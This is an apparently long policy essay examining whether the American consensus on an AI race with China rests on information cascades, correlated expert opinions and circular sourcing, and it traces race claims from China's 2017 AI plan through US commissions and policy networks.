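Once a cascade starts, further endorsements add no evidence, even though they make the claim look better supported. In the example, the claim is 75% likely to be true after Ana and Ben have endorsed it, and still 75% likely after a thousand more endorsements. If someone then publishes one contrary finding that is only as reliable as a single analyst's signal, the probability drops to about 57%. The next analyst with an unfavourable signal puts it at about 36% and rejects the claim, after which the group can reverse its view. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when signals are right 75% of the time, an average of ten such public findings per thousand people raises the chance of ending up in the correct cascade from 81% to 98%.

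They offer a village in New Mexico as a possible real case. In 1945 none of its 84 growers planted a new hybrid corn. In 1947, 60% did, because it yielded three times as much. In 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. The example is imperfect, though, because by then the growers could judge the corn by eating it and didn't need to go by what their neighbours planted.

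An observer can test for this fragility. People may also behave alike because dissent is penalized, because they want to conform, or because they benefit directly from doing what others do, but these causes usually make agreement more stable as more people join. So if belief in the race has survived a good deal of contrary public evidence, it is probably not a pure cascade. It could rest on strong evidence, or on interests or penalties that contrary findings don't affect.

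The model also fits some kinds of expert opinion better than others. It assumes that people see others' choices but not the evidence behind them. If everyone could see the evidence too, late deciders would almost always get the answer right. The model describes acts that show a person's position without the evidence for it, such as signing an open letter, co-sponsoring a bill or repeating that America must win. A report that publishes its own data does share evidence, so it can inform later readers even if earlier reports influenced its author. But a report that only restates someone else's data adds no new evidence.

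### What happened in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt published the best-known test in 1997 as *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. They picked one of two urns at random. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held the reverse, so a ball drawn from the urn pointed to the right answer two times in three. Six participants took turns drawing a ball in private and then announcing which urn they thought it came from, and they earned money for a correct guess. In the main version, the earlier guesses made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41, sometimes on the wrong urn.

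Other researchers doubted that participants were reasoning as the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found in their own experiment that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than correct probabilistic reasoning did. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated the work with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10% of them could make the deductions the theory requires.

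People who lean too heavily on their own evidence make worse choices for themselves, but they help the group because their choices reveal more of what they know to everyone who comes later. This tendency also means that agreement among AI policy experts who spoke in sequence isn't enough to show a cascade. An observer would need to find experts who endorsed the race despite having contrary evidence of their own.

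### The effective number of opinions

Experts who never copy anyone can still make the same mistakes if they trained in the same places and read the same reports. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

Take *n* experts who are equally accurate, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if one expert's error says nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of all *n* estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The average of *m* independent experts would have an error variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

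*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 give about as much information as 1.9 independent experts, since 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9. Adding more experts with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, and that limit is 2 here. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same limit for experts who give probabilities.

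| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Experts' opinions are often highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects correlations from earlier studies. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its page sales from the same five facts, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Correlations among experts were 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The practical result can be seen in economic forecasting, where *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found that averaging more members of a long-running survey of professional forecasters improves accuracy, but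 that the gain from each extra forecaster shrinks sharply.

In the formula, *r* is the correlation between experts' errors. The correlation between their answers can overstate it, because accurate experts agree with each other simply by being accurate. Researchers can measure errors only on questions whose answers are known. The most important premise of the racing argument is that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Nobody yet knows whether that is true, so any value of *r* for that premise is a guess.

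Broomell and Budescu also modelled why experts' opinions correlate. In their model, experts form an opinion by weighing several pieces of evidence. Two experts' opinions correlate more when they weigh the evidence alike and, especially, when the pieces of evidence are themselves correlated. Suppose one analyst judges China's progress by its data-centre construction and another by its chip purchases. They appear to use different evidence, but the two measures rise and fall together, so the analysts' agreement adds less information than it seems to.

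A shared opinion leader has a similar effect. In the model in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), each voter copies a leader with a fixed probability. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two voters is that probability squared. Twenty people who each copy the leader half the time have a correlation of 0.25 and are equivalent to about 3.5 independent people. To reach the correlation of 0.5 in the earlier example, each would have to copy the leader about 71% of the time.

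Adding a different kind of expert usually improves a panel's judgement more than adding another good expert of the same kind. Hogarth, whose work Broomell and Budescu summarise, found that adding people who lower the average correlation between panel members' opinions helps more than simply adding those with the best individual records.

### Hidden profiles

Even experts who hold different evidence may fail to share it. In a hidden profile problem, the facts that everyone in a group knows point to a worse answer, and the best answer appears only if members pool the facts that each holds alone.

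Stasser and Titus introduced the standard experiment in 1985. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom had the most good qualities. When every member received all the facts, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. Together the members still had all the facts they needed, but only 18% of those groups chose the best candidate.

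A later meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), combined 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They also talked far more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew.

Part of the reason is that facts more people know are more likely to come up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact only one knows comes up 30% of the time. People also arrive with a preference based on the shared facts, so a single fact against it looks like a minor exception.

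These experiments can't show how often real groups face a hidden profile, because the researchers built one into the task. But one could plausibly exist in the debate about the race. An engineer may know how quickly Chinese chip factories are improving, a reader of Chinese budget documents may know what Beijing is paying for, and a safety researcher at a frontier lab may know how unreliable the newest model is. Each might privately doubt one premise but assume that the overall case is sound because the others know better.

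### A procedure for testing a panel

The research suggests three checks for any group of experts who agree about the race, such as witnesses at a hearing or contributors to a think-tank report.

**Collecting opinions before discussion.** Each expert should answer privately before seeing anyone else's answer, and again anonymously after the discussion. The questions should cover the premises one at a time, since someone who thinks that AGI is near may doubt that China's government is trying to build it first. Experts should answer with probabilities, because an expert at 55% and one at 95% would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey that choices with only a few options hide private evidence in this way, while finely graded ones usually reveal it. If a group's average rises from 70% to 85% and the spread narrows, the organiser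 should check whether people heard new facts, which could justify the move, or only a round of similar opinions, which would not.

To find shared sources, the organiser asks each expert to list the evidence behind each probability, then traces every item back to whoever first collected the data or made the claim. Ten citations may lead to one estimate. *Combining Forecasts* (2020) says that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and that independence comes from using different data or different methods. So for each pair of experts, the organiser can record whether they share data, a method, both or neither. This can show whether the correlation *r* is more likely to be around 0.1 or 0.8, though it won't give an exact value. Twenty experts are equivalent to about seven independent opinions if *r* is 0.1, but barely more than one if it is 0.8.

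**Experts may hold evidence they never shared.** In separate interviews, the organiser asks each expert what they know that most others in the debate do not, and which premise it bears on. The organiser then compares the answers with the group's report or transcript. If several experts held facts against a premise and none of those facts appears in the report, the group may have missed a hidden profile. If the unshared facts mostly support the premise, the group's case is stronger than its report suggests. Some evidence will be classified, and an outsider can only note that it exists and that nobody outside government has tested it.

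All of this can be true even if no expert behaved badly. An expert may have said nothing because nobody asked. Detecting doubts that people hide on purpose, as in pluralistic ignorance, requires other methods.

### When experts agree because the evidence is good

The main objection to all these checks is that experts should agree when they have read the same good evidence. Doctors who accept a large clinical trial all rely on one source, and that doesn't make people doubt the treatment. A low effective number of opinions could mean that the field has found the best data.

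The objection is right that the formula measures how much the other experts add to the first one, not how good the first one is. Suppose that each of twenty experts forms an opinion by averaging ten equally useful facts, five of which they all share and five of which only that expert has. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, so the average of their opinions is worth 1.9 experts, or about 19 facts. The group holds 105 different facts, but a simple average wastes most of them because it counts the five shared facts twenty times. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies how a decision maker should weigh experts who depend on shared information. In practice, the decision maker should judge the shared facts once, on their merits, and ask each expert for the facts that only they have.

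If most experts on the AI race rely on a few sources, the case for the race depends on whether those sources are reliable.

Other data can help show whether experts agree because of shared evidence or social influence. The most direct test would be an experiment with readers who are new to the subject. One group would read the main evidence for a premise with all names removed, and another would see only a list of the prominent people and institutions that accept it. If the evidence persuades most of the first group, social influence isn't needed to explain the experts' agreement. If the first group remains unsure but the list persuades the second, the experts may also have been relying on who else accepted the premise.

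Existing records can also help identify independent opinions. An expert's view counts as independent if they reached it before it was popular, from data they had collected themselves. So does the view of an analyst abroad who has no ties to Washington and reached the same conclusion from the same documents. When a widely cited estimate is corrected or withdrawn, people who relied on the evidence should change their probabilities, while people who relied on each other's endorsements may not notice.

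Track records are the best evidence of experts' errors, but they take time to build. Experts can forecast things that will be settled within a year or two, such as the number of advanced chips that Chinese factories produce or the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a fixed test. If American experts all miss in the same direction, their errors are correlated, and their agreement on the larger premises should count for less than if they miss in different directions. However, skill on short-term questions about chips may not carry over to predicting what AGI would do to the balance of power.

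### What surveys have measured so far

No survey or forecasting study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how strongly AI policy experts' views on the race correlate, or how much of that correlation comes from shared sources. The closest is Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts whose opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

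Field's survey was about AI safety, not competition with China, and many of the respondents were technical researchers with no role in policy. It does suggest that AI experts' opinions cluster, so that knowing a person's view on one issue helps to predict the rest. If the same is true of the racing premises, an expert who accepts all five may not have judged each one separately. But the clusters don't show why people hold the same set of views, so a survey of policy experts would also have to ask what they had read, whom they had worked with and what they had thought before.

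## Tracing the race claim to its sources, 2017 to 2026

Most of the texts behind the racing consensus are public, so readers can check their sources. The race claim traces back to a Chinese government plan from July 2017 to make China a world leader in AI. The stronger claim, that Beijing is trying to build AGI before the United States does, came from Americans. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly made it to US intelligence officials that year, and by 2024 a congressional commission was recommending a crash programme to win a race to AGI. None of the best-known statements of the stronger claim cites a Chinese document that makes AGI a national goal.

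### China's 2017 plan and its American readers

China's State Council, the national cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the text available in English twelve days later. Under the plan's three stages, China would keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry would grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than a trillion in 2030. The plan does not list AGI as a goal for any stage.

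Americans could still find plenty of signs of competitive intent in the document. The State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage", called AI a new focus of international competition and included national defence among its uses. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, high-end chips and enough leading researchers. To explain the urgency, it asserted that the major developed countries had already made AI a national strategy and were trying to seize the initiative, but it named no country and cited no source. The document that Americans would use as evidence of Chinese intentions was therefore partly a reaction to Chinese planners' beliefs about what other countries intended.

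The translators published their own analysis alongside the text. In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot", because the moon landing had one clear objective, whereas this was a long wish list with little on how to fulfil it. Some phrases, he wrote, were there only to placate rival parts of the bureaucracy. He still thought the plan should not be dismissed, because Chinese officials spend real political capital and money on such documents. He also thought it was wrong to see it only as a bid for world domination, because it was so concerned with the health costs of an ageing population and with city transport.

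His co-authors differed in emphasis. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant, and they expected private companies to lead Chinese AI whatever the planners did. Elsa Kania took the plan's ambition more seriously. She pointed to its detailed agenda and the funding behind it, and wrote that China might surpass the United States. They disagreed even though all of them had worked through the plan in Chinese.

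Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. It cites a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race. Specialists continued to describe a messier effort in China. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) wrote that China's bureaucracy was only then "lurching into motion", well after the country's technology companies had made large investments of their own.

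By July 2019 the comparison with the space race was common. The Intercept criticised a Politico article that asked whether another "Sputnik moment" was coming, meaning a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957. Kania, by then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, told Politico that the city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI, while US government investment came to several billion. She was comparing an announced plan, which may not become spending, with money Washington was already investing. That summer Pete Buttigieg, a Democratic presidential candidate, warned in a debate that China could soon "run circles around us" in AI.

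### The 2021 commission

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. The commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans", as quoted by Transformer. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* describes the US government as not organising or investing to win against "a committed competitor". The commission wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

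The commission's claim was about technological leadership and military power, and it didn't depend on Beijing pursuing AGI. The Chinese plan is fair evidence for that claim, because a government that announces a date by which it intends to lead the world in AI is a committed competitor.

Defence specialists welcomed the report. Defense One's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published the day the report was released, took it for granted that China was "rapidly gaining" and praised the report as the start of a national technology strategy.

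### How AGI entered official documents

Between 2021 and 2024 the feared outcome changed from losing technological leadership to losing a race to AGI. Triolo, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, gives a critical account of this change in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He writes that people who worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general began to focus on China in 2021 and 2022, and then argued that whichever country reached AGI first could use it for strategic gain. Transformer describes similar ideas spreading through the Biden administration after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

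Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, was the most widely read version of the race claim. He argued that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, that the free world's survival was at stake, and that the United States should spend on the order of a trillion dollars on computing and energy capacity. About China, he only predicted that the Communist Party would come to recognize the importance of AGI.

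Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, dispute the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument. He wanted a healthy American lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to work on safety, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. They reply that he assumed both that China would not start a preventive war while falling behind and that Washington would care about a safety regime once it had won.

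Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000, put AGI at the top of its annual list of recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. On its website, the commission also says the defence secretary should give the AI industry a "DX rating" so that the project receives national priority.

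The recommendation doesn't say what China is doing. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission described the two countries as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology. That describes their relative positions but not Beijing's goals. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. This is a reason to want AGI first, but it would apply equally if China had no interest in AGI.

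The press made the recommendation sound stronger than it was. The Decoder reported in its headline that Congress was pushing for the programme, although only an advisory commission had done so. The Washington Times (2024) wrote that the panel wanted AI capabilities that "surpass anything China has created", which makes a Chinese achievement the benchmark. A reader of only these reports might reasonably conclude that the commission had found a Chinese AGI effort and that Congress was responding to it.

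### From DeepSeek to the present

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled good American ones. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Triolo took R1 as a sign that export controls had not stopped Chinese firms from developing advanced AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May that people had overhyped DeepSeek, but that it might become a closer competitor with enough computing power, which is an argument for keeping the controls.

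So people cited R1 to argue for deregulation, for export controls and against them. R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a strong model, but it was weaker evidence about the government. Amadori and colleagues cite two more relevant facts, a Bank of China announcement of one trillion yuan in investment and a report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Both suggest that the state values its AI industry highly, but a government following the 2017 plan would have the same reasons to do these things as one racing to AGI.

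By 2025, American politicians in both parties were speaking of the race as a settled fact. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples. In his farewell address that January, President Biden insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. At a Senate hearing in May, the Democrat Maria Cantwell sounded much like the Republican Ted Cruz when she said "we want to win against China".

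The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI, and adds that it is "imperative" for America and its allies to win. These lines present the race as a starting assumption that needs no source. The plan then sets out more than 90 federal policy actions, according to Burrows in *Beyond the Space Race*.

Critics have sometimes mistaken the Action Plan's race for a race to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the plan among the political calls for racing to AGI, alongside the commission's Manhattan Project. But Transformer reports that the plan aimed at dominance through wide adoption of American technology, and that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The shared word "race" makes the plan look like another endorsement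 of the AGI race claim, which some of the officials around the plan rejected.

In September 2026, while AI executives were calling for a slower pace, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that America was leading China and everyone else. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a sign that the race narrative has taken firm hold. Since then, American officials have continued to describe AI as a race while opening talks with Beijing. The talks and the incident channel that Bessent described change how the administration deals with China, but they came with no new public evidence about what China wants from AI.

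### What the claims about China rest on

The table sorts seven American statements by the support each offers for its main claim about China. It does not classify every footnote in the longer texts.

| Statement | Main claim about China | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Altman to intelligence officials, 2017 | Beijing has launched an AGI programme | Hearsay |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | China is a committed competitor in AI | China's plans, resources and progress |
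| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | The Party will wake up to AGI | A forecast |
| Recommendation of the US-China commission, November 2024 | None stated, though the word "racing" implies a rival | None |
| Sacks on R1, January 2025 | Chinese competition is close | A Chinese company's product |
| Opening of the AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None stated, though the race implies a rival | None |
| Trump, September 2026 | China is behind | None |

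Only one of the seven papers relies on Chinese plans, and it claims only that China wants to lead in AI. The two about Chinese government efforts to reach AGI rely on hearsay and a forecast. Three offer no evidence. None of the seven cites another American paper as proof of Chinese intentions, so the problem among these papers is missing evidence more than circular citation.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government could run a superintelligence programme, also relies on circular support. It refers to "growing calls" for more government involvement and cites the US-China commission's recommendation as the leading example. It also reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea to a wide audience. The growing number of calls therefore adds little support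 for the idea, because the people making them had been hearing about it from the same sources.

The public record could be thin even if the claim is true. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Beijing deliberates in private, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive changes in its rules. A secret programme would leave few public documents, and American officials may hold classified evidence they can't cite. But anyone outside government who repeats the claim for these reasons is trusting officials who have not shown what they know.

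### Working one claim back to its origin

Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project" is a good claim to trace because the chain of sources is short and has a clear end. It also shows that sceptics of the race can mistake repetition for confirmation as easily as its advocates can.

One of the most recent accounts, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, April 2026), reported that Altman had told officials that China had an AGI programme, and that intelligence agencies had found no evidence of one. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* and Transformer carry the same story, so anyone who searched for the claim would find three publications agreeing that it was baseless.

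Kanchwala and Transformer both credit *The New Yorker*, and Futurism's account contains the same quotations. The three accounts therefore count as one investigation, which relied on a few officials' memories or notes of meetings nearly a decade earlier.

All three accounts include an official's remark that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", but the story changed as it was retold. Transformer adds no interpretation of the remark. Futurism writes that the official concluded Altman had made it all up. Kanchwala writes that Altman reportedly tried to deceive the government, and attributes the finding of no evidence to "intelligence agencies" in general. But a sales pitch can exaggerate something the seller believes. The remark supports the conclusion that Altman used the claim to ask for money, but doesn't by itself show that he knew it was false.

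Futurism reports that when officials asked Altman for his source, he answered, "I've heard things." The claim can't be traced further without a document, a named person or a date.

A congressional commission's 2024 proposal for an American Manhattan Project doesn't confirm Altman's 2017 remark about a Chinese one. Someone searching less carefully could take it as confirmation because both use the same analogy, but they have nothing else in common, and the commission's recommendation doesn't refer to any Chinese programme.

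The same check reduces the number of independent critics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has argued that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and that almost everyone promoting it is in the West. Amadori and colleagues quote him at length, and Rendall and colleagues quote another passage from the same work. The Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with him, and *Triple Risk* shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*. These four publications are therefore perhaps two lines of research rather than evidence of broad scholarly agreement. They are still easier to check than most of the statements in the table, because Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-author cites Chinese government plans that readers can open.

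### Which texts influenced officials

The best evidence of a text's influence is an official who cites it or adopts its recommendations. The next best is a close match between a recommendation and a later policy. A text can be widely read in Washington and heavily covered in the press without affecting any decision.

The Chinese plan partly passes the stricter test. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Air Force, republished the English translation for its own readers as part of *In Their Own Words*. This shows that part of the American military thought the plan worth reading in full, but it doesn't show which of the translators' interpretations those readers accepted.

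The National Security Commission on AI has the best claim to have changed policy. It recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2021, and the Biden administration imposed such controls in October 2022. Jason Matheny, one of the people *WIRED* credits with the key work on the controls, had worked at the commission. But the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, well short of the fivefold increase the commission wanted. The administration had other reasons for the controls too, including a general belief that the United States should exploit the points in the supply chain where China depends on others.

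The evidence on Aschenbrenner's essay mostly shows that it was popular. The US-China commission proposed its Manhattan Project five months after the essay appeared, so the essay may have prompted the proposal. But the recommendation doesn't mention him, and both may have taken the idea from Silicon Valley, where it was already familiar. A draft or a commissioner's email citing the essay would settle whether it influenced the proposal.

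The commission's own recommendation quickly became famous. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, recalls that it made every AI policy researcher's phone light up at once, although little else in the long report caught the newsletter author's attention. The recommendation is not binding, and its clearest effect so far has been on other writers, who cite it as a sign that Washington takes AGI seriously.

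Unlike most authors, Altman met privately with the officials concerned. One of them looked into his claim and rejected it. The Action Plan affects policy whatever the basis for its opening, because federal agencies have to carry out its instructions.

### Whether race talk could create a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished the earliest academic warning about race language, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), in November 2017, soon after the language appeared and four months after China published its plan. They treated the narrative of a race and an actual race as separate dangers. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, so the narrative could do harm even if nobody was racing yet. They also acknowledged real changes in strategy, including China's newly announced ambitions, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would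 encourage countries to cooperate.

Talk of a race could start one even if neither government wants it. American leaders announce that they are racing for dominance. Chinese leaders can't be sure that this is only rhetoric, and being wrong would be dangerous, so they spend more and share less. Americans then take the spending and secrecy as proof that they were right about China. Each government is responding sensibly to what it can observe.

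People with very different views of China have accepted some form of this argument. CNAS (2019), Kania's own think tank, promoted an article arguing that the real danger to each country was a perceived race that led everyone to deploy unsafe systems, rather than falling behind. Dario Amodei, now a leading advocate of staying ahead of China, warned in 2017 that such a race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". *Mainframes*, from CSET, a Georgetown research centre whose former staff helped to design the export controls, similarly argues that perceptions of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* adds that if China takes American talk of AI domination seriously, it may try to act before the United States achieves it.

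The evidence that any of this has happened is limited. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting told her that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a direct report of American wording affecting a Chinese debate, but it comes from one person. Triolo points to something much larger, Huawei's efforts to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China. But those efforts respond to American export controls, which would have given China the same reason to make its own chips even if Washington had never mentioned a race.

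Critics of the consensus also disagree about how far talk of a race has created one. Triolo wrote in 2025 that an arms race to AGI now appeared to be a self-fulfilling prophecy. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, though they warned that it might feel compelled to if the race narrative took hold. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) also describes China as pursuing other goals. If they are right, nine years of race talk have not produced the race that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about, at least not the one to AGI. It could still happen, but critics can't say both that the AGI race is a fiction and that American rhetoric has already created it.

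A Chinese policy document that cited American statements about dominance as a reason to pursue AGI would be much stronger evidence. It would have a precedent, since the State Council justified its 2017 plan partly by citing other countries' AI strategies.

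## Mapping the ties among labs, think tanks and officials

Many of the people who spread the race claim, or turned it into policy, had worked at the same organisations or taken money from the same funders. Transformer describes two clusters: think tanks, foundations and officials who were influential under Biden, and technology investors and companies with close links to Trump's White House. These ties show how a belief could have spread, but it would take more evidence to show that it spread that way, because colleagues often disagree and people often reach the same view without knowing each other.

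### How to draw the map

A researcher mapping these ties should write down a rule for whom to include before looking at anyone's career. Someone who starts with one well-known figure and then adds that person's former colleagues will find a tight network. Picking people by role is better, for example by including everyone who held a senior post in the offices that drafted a particular regulation.

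A researcher mapping these ties records each person's jobs, board seats, grants and investments, with dates and a source for each. Each type of tie should have its own column, since a salaried job involves much more contact than a small shareholding. The dates matter because two people who worked at the same think tank five years apart may never have met.

The result is a grid with people as rows and organisations as columns. Two people have a tie if they share an organisation. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the density of the network is the proportion of those pairs that have a tie. A simple measure of overlap between two organisations is the number of people who have worked at both, divided by the number who have worked at either. A third measure, betweenness, is how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. People with high betweenness connect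 groups that otherwise have little contact.

All of these measures depend on public records, which rarely include friendships or phone calls, and none of them measures what anyone believes.

### The people behind the 2022 chip controls

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the October 2022 chip controls as a landmark in US–China relations. According to Transformer's summary, *WIRED* later traced the key work on them to a few people who had overlapped at both the Georgetown think tank CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They included Jason Matheny, as well as Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both went on to advise the White House on technology.

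Matheny's career connects more of the cluster than anyone else's. He researched existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded CSET, worked at the National Security Commission on AI and later became chief executive of RAND, a large policy research organisation. Transformer also includes in the cluster Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which he set up to continue the commission's work.

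Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. It concentrates on global catastrophic risks, and its main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation funded both CSET and RAND, and it committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

Other people supported the controls for different reasons. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security when it issued them, was a longtime defence official, according to The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026). He told The Wire China that the controls were necessary because AI would drive the future of military operations, which a person can believe without expecting AGI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already said that September that the United States needed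 "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats that speech as the motive for the controls. An NZ Herald account presents them as the culmination of the whole administration's concern about China's technological ambitions. Both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

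The former CSET staff may well have shaped the design and timing of the controls, but they didn't have to persuade the government that China was a rival. Drafts and memos from 2021 and 2022 would show how much the staff influenced the rules.

### The Horizon fellowships

Open Philanthropy also paid to launch the Horizon fellowships, which have drawn more criticism than any other part of the cluster. The Horizon Institute for Public Service gives people with technical knowledge about ten weeks of part-time training, then pays them to work for a year or two in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch CSET and had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI, as he explains in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Matheny sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time.

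*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises *Politico*'s October 2023 report on the programme. *Politico* found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows, including one with each of the three senators who were Chuck Schumer's main lieutenants on AI legislation. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI, and others worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments. The complaint in *Politico* was that the network steered Washington towards AI's long-term risks and away from rules that would bind technology companies now. As Lazzaro summarises it, the complaint does not concern China.

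The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connects the fellows to China policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Examiner found two fellows whose Horizon profiles mention export controls. One "supported" them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the 2025 bill to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips, also hosted a fellow. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

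This is weak evidence of influence. Staff at the bureau that runs export controls are likely to work on them, whatever they believe. Two profiles also mean little without a count of all the fellows and what they worked on. The Examiner counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, but these are only part of the programme.

Horizon told the Examiner that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions", that host offices decide what fellows work on, and that it does not screen applicants for ideology. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the beginning, and that Horizon turns down donors who want to influence specific policies. He added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of them. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog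 group, still sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

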